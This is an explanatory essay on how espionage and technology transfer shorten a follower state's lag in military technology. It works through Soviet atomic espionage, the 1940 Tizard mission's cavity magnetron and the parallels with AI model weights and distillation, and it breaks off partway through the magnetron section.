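# How espionage and technology transfer shorten a military follower's lag, from the atomic bomb to AI

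## What a follower's lag is and how a transfer can shorten it

States rarely acquire a new military technology at the same time. One gets it first, and others follow through their own work, borrowing, or both. Spies have stolen drawings, allies have shared them, governments have bought foreign engines and taken them apart, and scientists have read what their rivals published. How followers catch up is now a question for artificial intelligence too. The leading developers are mostly American, their nearest followers are mostly Chinese, and the gap is months rather than the years it was for older weapons.

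The *leader* is the first state or firm to reach a given level of capability, and a *follower* is one that reaches it later. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching that level and the follower doing so.

### The choice of milestone

A follower's lag depends on which milestone is used to measure it. A chapter by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) gives the dates of nuclear tests. The United States first exploded a fission bomb in 1945, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so France lagged by fifteen years and China by nineteen. For the hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusion, the dates are 1952 for the United States, 1967 for China and 1968 for France. By this measure China lagged by fifteen years and France by sixteen, which put China ahead of France.

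A follower also has more work to do after a first test before it has a usable weapon. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources recalled that the people who designed the parts of the early American bombs "almost had to be there" at assembly, because nobody else understood how the parts worked. Armed forces need many weapons that ordinary crews can store, maintain and use. The *fielding lag* is measured to the point when armed forces use the weapon in quantity. The invented figures below show how much these measures of lag can differ for the same follower.

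| Milestone | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |
| Entry into service | Year 2 | Year 8 | 6 years |
| One hundred in service | Year 4 | Year 13 | 9 years |

If the follower's factories are the slow part, a stolen design might bring the first of these dates forward without changing the last.

*Time saved* is the lag the follower would have had without the transfer, minus the lag it had. The first lag never happened, so it can only be estimated, and the estimate can be far off. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, collects American forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb made around the end of the Second World War. Intelligence agencies thought 1953 most probable, Leslie Groves, the director of the American bomb project, predicted twenty years, and President Truman thought "never". The Soviet test came in 1949. Someone who takes one of these forecasts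 as the no-espionage case could credit the spies with saving four years, saving sixteen, or making the bomb possible at all, but the forecasters may simply have underrated Soviet science.

A follower's lag is different from the length of its programme. Britain began its postwar bomb project in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952, so its programme lasted five years, but it lagged seven years behind the first American test in 1945. A transfer can reduce the lag by shortening the work or by leading a government to start sooner.

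### The channels

A *transfer* is any movement of knowledge, designs, hardware or people from leader to follower. Theft is the most notorious channel, and it usually yields documents. Allies can give each other documents too, along with visits, training and someone to call when a part fails. A sale gives the buyer a working object to use, measure and perhaps copy. The victor in a war can capture equipment and the engineers who made it. Open publication reaches every follower at once, free of charge.

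A follower also learns from others' success that a technology can be built, even if nobody sends it any information. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, many in France thought only a superpower could build an atomic bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed itself to building a weapon in 1954. Later programmes also knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs had worked, so they could fund one and leave the other for later.

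In AI the channels are the same, but what passes through them needs some explanation.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up, which its developer sets through expensive training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Stealing them is therefore more like stealing a finished machine than stealing its blueprint, though the thief does not get the data and methods used to produce them.

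*Distillation* is training one AI model on the outputs of another. A follower can ask a leader's model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones, without breaking into the leader's systems. Developers also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so using distillation does not prove that a developer copied a rival's model.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Followers who can run the model have its abilities from the day of release.

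*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. These chips have to be manufactured, so a thief can't copy them in hours the way a model's weights can be copied.

The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given date. Developers keep some models unreleased, so the lag between two sides' best public models may differ from the lag between their best models overall.

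### The critical path

Suppose a follower needs five years to design a weapon and four years to produce the material for it, and does both at the same time. The weapon is ready after five years. If a spy delivers the leader's design at the start, the design work takes only one year, but the material still takes four, so the weapon is ready after four years instead of five.

Project managers call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the *critical path*. If design takes time D and production takes time P, the finishing time here is the larger of the two, max(D, P). Speeding up a task saves time only if it is on the critical path, and only until some other task becomes the slowest.

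| Case | Design | Material | Weapon ready | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 5 years | 4 years | Year 5 | – |
| Stolen design | 1 year | 4 years | Year 4 | 1 year |
| Stolen production method | 5 years | 2 years | Year 5 | None |
| Both | 1 year | 2 years | Year 2 | 3 years |

The two thefts together save three years, although one alone would save a year and the other nothing. This makes it hard to credit a particular spy or document with a particular number of months.

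An outsider can seldom fill in such a table for a real programme. Almost every country that built a bomb had to make its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, while it was designing the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore conclude that nobody can tell from the dates how long the design alone would have taken. In the American programme, most of the labour seems to have gone into making the material. At the peak, about 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had a technical staff of around 3,000.

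The example is too simple because the two tasks are not independent. A design determines which material the factories must make and how much, so a follower that knows this early can avoid building the wrong plant. A stolen design may therefore shorten production as well, in which case one year would be too low an estimate of the time saved.

In AI, how much a transfer shortens the lag depends largely on whether the follower lacks methods or compute. A follower waiting for chips gains little from learning how the leader trains its models, but if it obtains the weights, it skips the training run and needs only enough compute to use the model.

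### What the documents leave out

Another assumption in the worked example was that a stolen design replaces four years of design work. Often it replaces much less, because the designers never wrote down part of what they knew. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that there are "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep one's balance on a bicycle. *Tacit knowledge* is skill of this kind, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, so a spy can photograph it.

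The best-known demonstration is the sociologist Harry Collins's study of the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff and those of five North American laboratories. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins interviewed had built one using only written sources, even internal reports, though several had tried. They learned through visits, telephone calls and staff moving between laboratories. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

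In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave a simple example of what was missing. The wire from a large capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, or its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from firing. A circuit diagram doesn't show this, so people who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. Those who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold it up near the electrode.

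The experts sometimes could not supply the missing point because they did not know it themselves. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a recipient found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not sharing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

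Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent so much on writing everything down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer, even one trained in the relevant physics, takes five years to become useful, and one had tried and failed to put the craft into a classified textbook. American officials say that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon China had already tested, but Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze the core.

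But tacit knowledge matters more for some steps than for others. Four countries followed the United States from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than the Americans had. The boundary between tacit and written knowledge can also shift. By the time Collins wrote, one journal article on the TEA laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build the laser from it, though the laboratory began by telephoning the authors.

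### Who can use what they obtain

The same documents are more useful to some followers than to others, because followers differ in their ability to use them. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave this ability its name and defined it, for a firm, as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. For a state copying weapons, the equivalent is the ability to understand, reproduce and improve what it obtains. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that it grows as a by-product of the firm's own research and manufacturing. One expert who reads the foreign journals is not enough, because colleagues must know enough to use what the expert passes on. A firm that stays out of a field early may be unable to enter it later.

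Iraq's nuclear programme, which began in the mid-1970s, shows what purchases can achieve without that base. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought vacuum furnaces, a press suited to shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and computer programs relevant to weapons. By 1991 it still had no practical design. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise a shortage of skilled people, but skill was not the only thing Iraq lacked, because Israel had bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply plutonium and other governments had intercepted some of the purchases.

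If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a transfer need not save more time when the gap is larger. A follower far behind cannot use what it gets, while one close behind can use it well but would soon have developed it anyway. The most time should be saved by followers in between, which have trained people and working factories but are stuck on a problem the leader has solved.

### The advantage of backwardness

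Economic history offers a more optimistic view of the follower's position. Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that countries which industrialise late develop differently from the early ones, including in how fast they grow. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, explains the mechanism. The contrast between a stagnant economy at home and what others have achieved creates political pressure, which produces institutions that substitute for whatever the country lacks. England industrialised through the market, Germany relied on large banks, and Russia, further behind, relied on the state. The more backward the country, the more it depended on borrowed, advanced technology, and a successful latecomer grew in a decisive spurt, proportionally faster than its predecessors had.

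For weapons, this "advantage of backwardness" implies that a follower who can borrow should develop them faster than the leader did, with fewer dead ends and at lower cost. Although this expectation is reasonable, every later nuclear programme appears to have taken longer than the American original, even those that set out to copy it. This evidence is not decisive, because few followers could match American resources. Fishlow also notes that Gerschenkron's scheme gives too little weight to domestic politics and to the many latecomers who failed. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli go further and argue that modern weapons have become too complex for followers to still have this advantage.

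### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Case histories are the best guide to how a transfer shortens a lag, because a historian with access to both sides' archives can follow a document from the spy to the designers and see which tasks it replaced. They are a weaker guide to how much time the transfer saved, because someone has to judge what the lag would have been without it, and because the cases that come to light are not a random sample of those that occurred.

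Comparisons across many weapons or firms replace that judgment with an average. The average can mislead because followers choose what to copy. If they steal mainly what they cannot build themselves, the projects that involve theft will be the harder ones, and theft will appear to save less time than it did.

Analysts can measure a lag in AI by giving two countries' models the same test and counting the months between the dates when each country reached a given score. This gives the lag only for that test and doesn't show what caused it.

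Experiments come closest to showing how a follower would have done without a transfer, because researchers can train one model with a rival's outputs and a similar model without them. But they are usually small and cover only part of the problem. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory had three young physicists who knew nothing of weapons work design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to produce plutonium or cast explosives.

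Much of the recent material on AI consists of accusations by companies or governments that a rival has copied or stolen. The accuser may hold records that nobody else can see, but it may also want tighter export controls or protection from a competitor. A detailed accusation can be decent evidence that someone tried to copy, but it is poor evidence of how many months the attempt saved. MacKenzie and Spinardi had a similar problem with the weapons designers they studied, who had reason to stress unwritten, tacit knowledge because a ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. They therefore looked to people with other interests. Laboratory members who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and computer specialists did not claim that calculation was enough, though they might have liked to.

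## Case history: Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The bomb was close to a copy of the plutonium bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, and its designers worked from a description that Soviet agents had obtained before the war ended. Since the late 1980s historians have interviewed the surviving scientists and read many of the documents. They now know a good deal about which stolen papers reached whom, but how many months those papers saved is still a matter of judgment.

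The papers went to physicists who could understand them. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), stresses this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two physicists from Leningrad, had used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for their 1940 memorandum, which set off the British bomb project. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped most of the Soviet work.

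### What the spies supplied, and when

The first reports came from Britain. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked to check Frisch and Peierls's argument, concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. (Enriched uranium contains more of the scarce isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium.) The committee expected the work to take two or three years. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed the committee's report to Soviet intelligence, and it was in Moscow by October.

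The report from British sources saved the Soviet project no time for a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because their material was so good. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project, first saw the report around November 1942. Melita Norwood, secretary to a director of the British project, also supplied information throughout the war, though Sarah Pruitt writes for History.com that its value to the Soviet programme is unclear.

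Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, began passing on secrets in 1941 as a physicist in the British project and continued after he moved to the United States. According to Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, hardly any other senior researcher knew as much about both design and production. Fuchs first helped design the American gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, and worked out the theory of its control system. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions and was one of the few people who thoroughly understood how implosion compresses the core.

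One of Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos described a problem with plutonium. The simplest way to set off a bomb is to fire one piece of fissile material into another, as in a gun, and this works for enriched uranium. But plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope whose atoms often split on their own. The neutrons they release would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos confirmed this only in 1944, when it received plutonium from a reactor, and had to abandon its plutonium gun for implosion. Holloway regards this news as very important to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to measure. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Fuchs followed it with a detailed description of the implosion bomb.

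Other people at Los Alamos reported on the same device. Theodore Hall, a very young physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb, began passing on material about implosion in late 1944. According to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), David Greenglass, an army machinist, machined models of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inwards, and gave the Soviets a physical sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Neither knew as much as Fuchs, but Moscow could compare their material with his reports.

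Klehr and Haynes identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, an army technician with some training in electrical engineering. He reached Los Alamos in December 1944 and worked on the circuits that fired the detonators. What he handed over is uncertain. The lawyer who acted as his go-between told an FBI informant that Seborer had supplied "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But according to a 1947 message from Soviet intelligence headquarters, Seborer's group had hardly done any spying. The New York Times suggested in 2020 that he had played a crucial part in the Soviet copy of the bomb. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, rejects this because a technician in Seborer's post would have known nothing about enriching uranium or producing plutonium. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) likewise rates Fuchs's information as almost certainly the most useful.

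### From the intelligence files to the laboratories

In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote two memoranda on the British material for Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister who then supervised the project. He judged that the material was probably genuine rather than a deliberate deception, although Soviet laboratories lacked the equipment to check parts of it. Soviet physicists had favoured centrifuges for enriching uranium, but because the British preferred gaseous diffusion, Kurchatov proposed pursuing that as well. In the second memorandum he noted scattered remarks about a new element, soon to be called plutonium, which a reactor could make from ordinary uranium. If it worked in a bomb, the project would not need to enrich uranium. He asked the intelligence service to find out what American laboratories knew about it.

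Igor Kurchatov judged that espionage had yielded "very important guidelines for our research" (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The early material contained no bomb design, but it showed a small and badly equipped laboratory which methods were promising. The project still did not move quickly. In a September 1944 letter to Beria, Kurchatov called the state of the uranium work "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov*, Wilson Center).

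The volume of stolen documents grew much faster than the project. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, mentions a batch of about 3,000 pages that Kurchatov reviewed after an earlier large one. The physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war, found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Most were American reports on nuclear measurements, several types of reactor, gaseous diffusion plants and the test of the bomb.

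Very few Soviet scientists saw any of the stolen intelligence. Holloway explains that Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from and shared some of it only with Khariton, who headed the weapons laboratory. Other scientists believed that a separate Soviet group had been working on the same problem, or that Kurchatov had remarkable intuition. Since nobody could cite a stolen report, the scientists still had to confirm stolen results by experiment, but the intelligence saved them the time they would have spent on wrong guesses.

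Soviet scientists treated the bomb's design differently, as a pattern to follow. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to produce one quickly. They also had reason to fear failure. A rumor spread among the scientists that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments, from execution downwards, in case the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the rumor suggests why people in their position would choose a design that had already worked over one they thought might be better.

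### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

A plutonium bomb requires a long series of industrial steps. Miners dig uranium ore, and a factory turns it into very pure metal. Tens of tons of that metal go into a reactor, where a small part of the uranium becomes plutonium. Chemists then separate the plutonium from the intensely radioactive fuel, and metallurgists shape it into a core. A project can build the plants for the later steps in advance but cannot run them until the earlier steps have produced the material they need.

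The Soviet project was short of uranium from the start. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's institute, Laboratory No. 2, had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's known supply, and in 1945 American troops removed about a thousand tons of oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control.

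The Soviet Union found its early supply of uranium in defeated Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there to look for it. Company records showed that a firm had shipped several hundred tons, and after military counterintelligence interrogated the firm's manager, he said it had gone to Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name. The two physicists found nothing in the first nine they visited, but in the tenth they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels in a leather tannery's warehouse. Another Soviet team found nearly 100 tons at a factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds.

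Uranium oxide is usually about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so 300 tons of it would contain roughly 250 tons of uranium. The experimental reactor took 46 tons and the first production reactor took 150, for a total of 196 tons. This agrees with Oleynikov's conclusion that the German uranium was enough to start both.

The main dates were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | First kilogram of Soviet uranium metal |
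| May 1945 | Laboratory No. 2 has 7 tons of uranium oxide |
| Summer 1945 | Search teams bring back about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin makes the bomb a crash programme, two weeks after Hiroshima |
| Spring 1946 | The weapons laboratory under Khariton opens |
| December 1946 | The first experimental reactor starts |
| June 1948 | The first production reactor starts, in the Urals |
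| Mid-1949 | Enough plutonium for one bomb |
| 29 August 1949 | First test, of the copied plutonium bomb |
| 1951 | First highly enriched uranium |
| 24 September 1951 | Test of a bomb of Soviet design |

The Soviet project grew enormously after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. By 1951 it had more than 600,000. About half of them mined or prospected for uranium, mostly in Eastern Europe, and most of the rest built the plants or worked in them.

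Even so, the project fell behind schedule. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the date was impossible. The delay was partly due to the production reactor, which engineers had to shut down for repairs. Holloway recalls that it was closed for a year, but the closure must have been shorter, since the reactor started in June 1948 and had produced the plutonium for a bomb about a year later.

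### What the stolen design could save

The dates of the Soviet project suggest that producing fissile material, rather than designing the bomb, limited its pace most of the time. The designers had a description of a working bomb in 1945, a year before their laboratory opened. They tested a bomb in 1949, within a few months of having enough plutonium for one.

The Americans started their first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested their first bomb just over 31 months later. The Soviet programme took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test. The Soviet lag was therefore already about four years when the first Soviet reactor started, and it hardly changed afterwards, even though the Soviet designers had a description of the bomb, which the Americans had to invent during their 31 months.

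The stolen design may have saved the Soviet project little time, because plutonium production set the pace in both countries. Or espionage may have allowed the project to match the American pace, when it would otherwise have taken much longer in a country devastated by war. This second reading is more plausible than it first looks, because every later nuclear programme seems to have taken longer than the American one.

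The copy was ready at about the same time as the plutonium, in the middle of 1949, so the stolen design saved only the time that Soviet designers working on their own would have needed after that date. Three different assumptions about how long they would have taken give three different estimates of the time saved.

| Unaided design ready | Plutonium ready | First test | Time saved by the stolen design |
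|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1949 or earlier | Mid-1949 | August 1949 | None |
| Mid-1950 | Mid-1949 | Mid-1950 | About 1 year |
| September 1951 | Mid-1949 | September 1951 | About 2 years |

The first row is conceivable, because Khariton's laboratory had more than three years between its opening and the arrival of the plutonium, and Los Alamos went from its opening to a test in 27 months. But Los Alamos had a large staff that included many of the world's best physicists, and it received reactor-made plutonium a year before the test.

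Without Fuchs's warning about plutonium guns, Soviet designers might have spent the first years on one, because it was the simpler device, and learned that it would not work only when they could measure plutonium from their own reactors. The experimental reactor could have given them traces of plutonium after 1946, in time to change course. If they had found out only from the production reactor's output in 1949, they would have had to begin serious work on implosion when they already had the plutonium. Los Alamos took about a year to get from the same discovery to a successful test, and it had already done some research on implosion. In that case, the first Soviet test would have come in the second half of 1950 or later.

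The bomb tested in September 1951 is the best evidence of what the Soviet designers could do unaided. It was their own design and was lighter than the 1949 bomb, which was a copy of the American one. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, gives its yield as 38 kilotons of TNT, nearly twice that of the 1949 bomb. The test came 25 months after the first one, but that gap is not necessarily the time the stolen design saved.

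Two years is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong in either direction. Building the copy taught Khariton's group to cast explosive lenses, fire them at the same instant and measure the result, which helped with the second bomb. A team without that experience might have needed until after 1951. On the other hand, the copy had priority until August 1949. If the scientists' own design had been the only one, the whole laboratory would have worked on it from 1946, and they would have had no reason to wait until it was better than the American bomb.

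Stolen papers may also have shortened the production work, which was on the critical path. Kurchatov learned of the plutonium route partly from intelligence in 1943, and the files included descriptions of American reactors. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* says that people in the West had long known that the first Soviet reactor, like the bomb, was almost an exact copy. If so, espionage also gave the Soviets plutonium earlier, and the tables above leave out part of the time saved.

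Such help sometimes achieved little, as with enriched uranium. Fuchs had inside knowledge of the American diffusion plant, and the secret police's files described such installations. German scientists whom the Soviet Union had brought back after the war also worked on enrichment, and Oleynikov writes that they contributed more often there than in any other area. Yet the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, six years after the Americans had enough for the Hiroshima bomb. According to Holloway, if the enriched uranium had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb. That type needs no implosion, so the design that Fuchs described would not have made the first test any earlier.

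The fielding lag depended on production even more, since each bomb after the first required its own plutonium, from the same mines and reactors.

### Estimates of the time saved

Most published estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union lie between one and two years, though some are higher. The Carnegie Corporation reports Holloway's view as "months or even years". In *Stalin and the Bomb*, he judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which puts the saving at two to three years. He reasons that the country had strong physicists, radiochemists and engineers who would have succeeded on their own, though more slowly, and that they would have had Stalin's full support after Hiroshima in any case.

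In 1951 a committee of the United States Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union 18 months or more. The committee based this on what Fuchs and other known spies could have given away, and it knew almost nothing about conditions inside the Soviet project. In the 1990s the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. These figures are not independent measurements, because people who made estimates after the Soviet archives opened knew of the 1951 test and were probably influenced by the interval between the 1949 and 1951 tests.

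Khariton gave no single figure that settles how much espionage helped, and his statements can seem to conflict. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists produced the bomb, and suggest that members of the secret service had exaggerated their part. But Carr notes that Khariton also wrote that the Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs, and even proposed a medal. These statements are compatible if the copied design spared the physicists some mistaken approaches and reduced the risk of a failed first test, but left them nearly all the work. Khariton had a reputation to defend, so his admission that the first bomb was a copy deserves more weight than his defence of the physicists.

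Pavel Sudoplatov, a secret police general who had handled atomic intelligence after the war, claimed that the spies had contributed far more. An excerpt from his 1994 memoir named J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr as Soviet sources, as The New York Review of Books recounts. If these scientists had been helping Moscow, an estimate that espionage saved one or two years might well be too low. But the FBI said that it had no credible evidence for the charge, and Sudoplatov is unreliable on other points too. For example, he wrote that a Soviet deception had misled Western analysts about uranium, but *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their mistake to prewar geological surveys.

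Klehr and Haynes focus on the spies. In their study of Seborer, they establish who he was, whom he worked for and where he fled. They conclude only that he must have supplied something important, because he received a Soviet decoration in 1964. Such records provide little evidence of what a Soviet designer would have done in the next year if he had not received the information.

Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the uranium captured in Germany had saved a year. This was Kurchatov's one estimate about something plainly on the critical path. Holloway takes him to mean a year in building the first reactor, while Oleynikov takes him to mean a year for the whole project. The two may amount to the same thing, because the production reactor and the plutonium had to wait for the uranium. Oleynikov also suggests that the German uranium may have done more than anything else to speed up the programme.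 On these figures, the uranium that Soviet teams found in a few weeks of 1945 saved about as much time as the lower estimates give for the whole spy network.

### The Western forecasts

When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death in 1951 for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, he said they had given it the bomb "years before our best scientists predicted". This treats the error in the forecasts as the time espionage saved, and the forecasts show why that does not work.

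| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for a Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, American science administrators | 1944 | Three or four years' work for a capable country | About right, counting from 1945 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About five years, so 1951 | About 2 years too late |
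| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 "most probable", mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |

Groves alone gave several estimates of how long a Soviet bomb would take. Gordin quotes him in September 1945 expecting eight years with a major effort or up to ten at a peacetime pace, in October five to twenty years, and in November fifteen to twenty. People with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates, and their predictions were less accurate. Most of the physicists did not know, as Groves did, that the Allies had cornered the uranium market. He correctly expected uranium and industry to be the Soviet Union's main difficulties, but he did not foresee how much labour and money Stalin would take from a ruined economy to overcome them.

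Gordin points out that few forecasters specified whether having the bomb meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Five years was a popular forecast in 1945 and was still popular in 1948, even though only two of the original five years remained.

In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, further analysis had led the agency to a more precise but less accurate forecast, with mid-1953 as the most probable date. It repeated this date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury, a CIA historian, finds that the analysts relied on old geological surveys that showed little Soviet uranium.

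The analysts had good evidence against this. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for such pure calcium on that scale was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts kept to the geological figures because a programme of that size needed more uranium than they thought the Soviet Union had.

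In June 1947 they also tried a simpler method. They assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just started a small experimental reactor, added the time the Americans had taken to get from that point to a bomb, and arrived at January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The first Soviet reactor had started six months earlier. With the correct starting date, the same calculation gives the summer of 1949. An analyst could thus have forecast the Soviet test almost to the month without knowing about any spies. The CIA could therefore miss by four years for reasons unrelated to theft. The spies may still have saved time, since the Soviet project might have been slower than the American one without them.

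The agency's forecast made no allowance for espionage. Steury notes that as late as 1950 its analysts did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project. That makes mid-1953 look like a ready-made estimate of when the bomb would have come without spies. Suppose F is the forecast date, A the actual date, and N the date on which the Soviet Union would really have had a bomb without espionage. Then

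F − A = (F − N) + (N − A).

The left side is the forecast error, which anyone can look up. On the right, N − A is the time that espionage saved, and F − N is the forecaster's misjudgment of Soviet uranium, industry and determination. The time saved is the same for every forecaster, so the wide differences between their errors come entirely from F − N. That term would still be unknown even if every stolen document were public.

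Kurchatov, who knew what the spies had supplied, promised a bomb for 1947. The Soviet test came about two years after that, but still years earlier than Washington had expected.

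## Case history: wartime sharing between allies

Wartime allies could question the people who wrote the reports they received, which Soviet designers working from stolen reports could not do. In 1940 and 1941 Britain gave the United States a new radar valve and a jet engine, along with drawings, working samples and access to the people who had made them. American engineers copied the valve in about six weeks and flew a jet a year after the engine arrived.

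### What Britain gave away, and why

By the late summer of 1940 Germany had occupied most of Western Europe and was trying to win control of the air over England. Britain had several promising military inventions but few factories free to make them, while the neutral United States had far more industrial capacity. Henry Tizard, a scientist who chaired the British government's Aeronautical Research Committee, thought that bargaining over each secret would take too long, and proposed simply handing them over so that American industry could use them. Winston Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt disagreed at first. Officials also feared that the most valuable device would reach German intelligence, according to *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985).

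Tizard flew ahead in August, and the rest of the mission reached Washington on 12 September. They brought a cavity magnetron, a valve that generates very short radio waves, and a locked metal deed box of papers. The papers covered a fuse that would set off a shell near its target, gunsights, self-sealing fuel tanks, plastic explosives and Frisch and Peierls's argument that an atomic bomb was possible. When the visitors described the bomb idea to Enrico Fermi in New York, he was highly sceptical.

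On 19 September the two sides compared their radar. The British described their chain of early-warning stations, thinking the Americans had nothing similar, and learned that the US Navy had an almost identical set. The Americans had also built an experimental 10-centimetre radar, but its transmitter was too weak and they did not know how to improve it. Edward Bowen and John Cockcroft, two physicists on the British team, then showed them the magnetron. The British saw that American firms could help with receivers. President Roosevelt would not release the Norden bombsight, so Tizard asked for its outside dimensions so that British bombers could have room for it if Roosevelt changed his mind.

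### How the cavity magnetron works

A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. To tell where a target is, it needs a narrow beam, and the width of the beam depends on the wavelength λ and the width D of the antenna:

beam width ≈ λ / D (in radians).

A radar dish 75 centimetres across fits in the nose of a night fighter. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, its beam is about 8 degrees wide, narrow enough to lead a pilot to a bomber. At 40 centimetres, the beam is about 30 degrees wide, and much of its energy strikes the ground.

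Ordinary valves could not produce short waves at high power. Electrons take time to cross a valve, and at very short wavelengths the voltage reverses before they arrive. Shrinking the valve shortens the crossing, but a tiny valve cannot handle much power.

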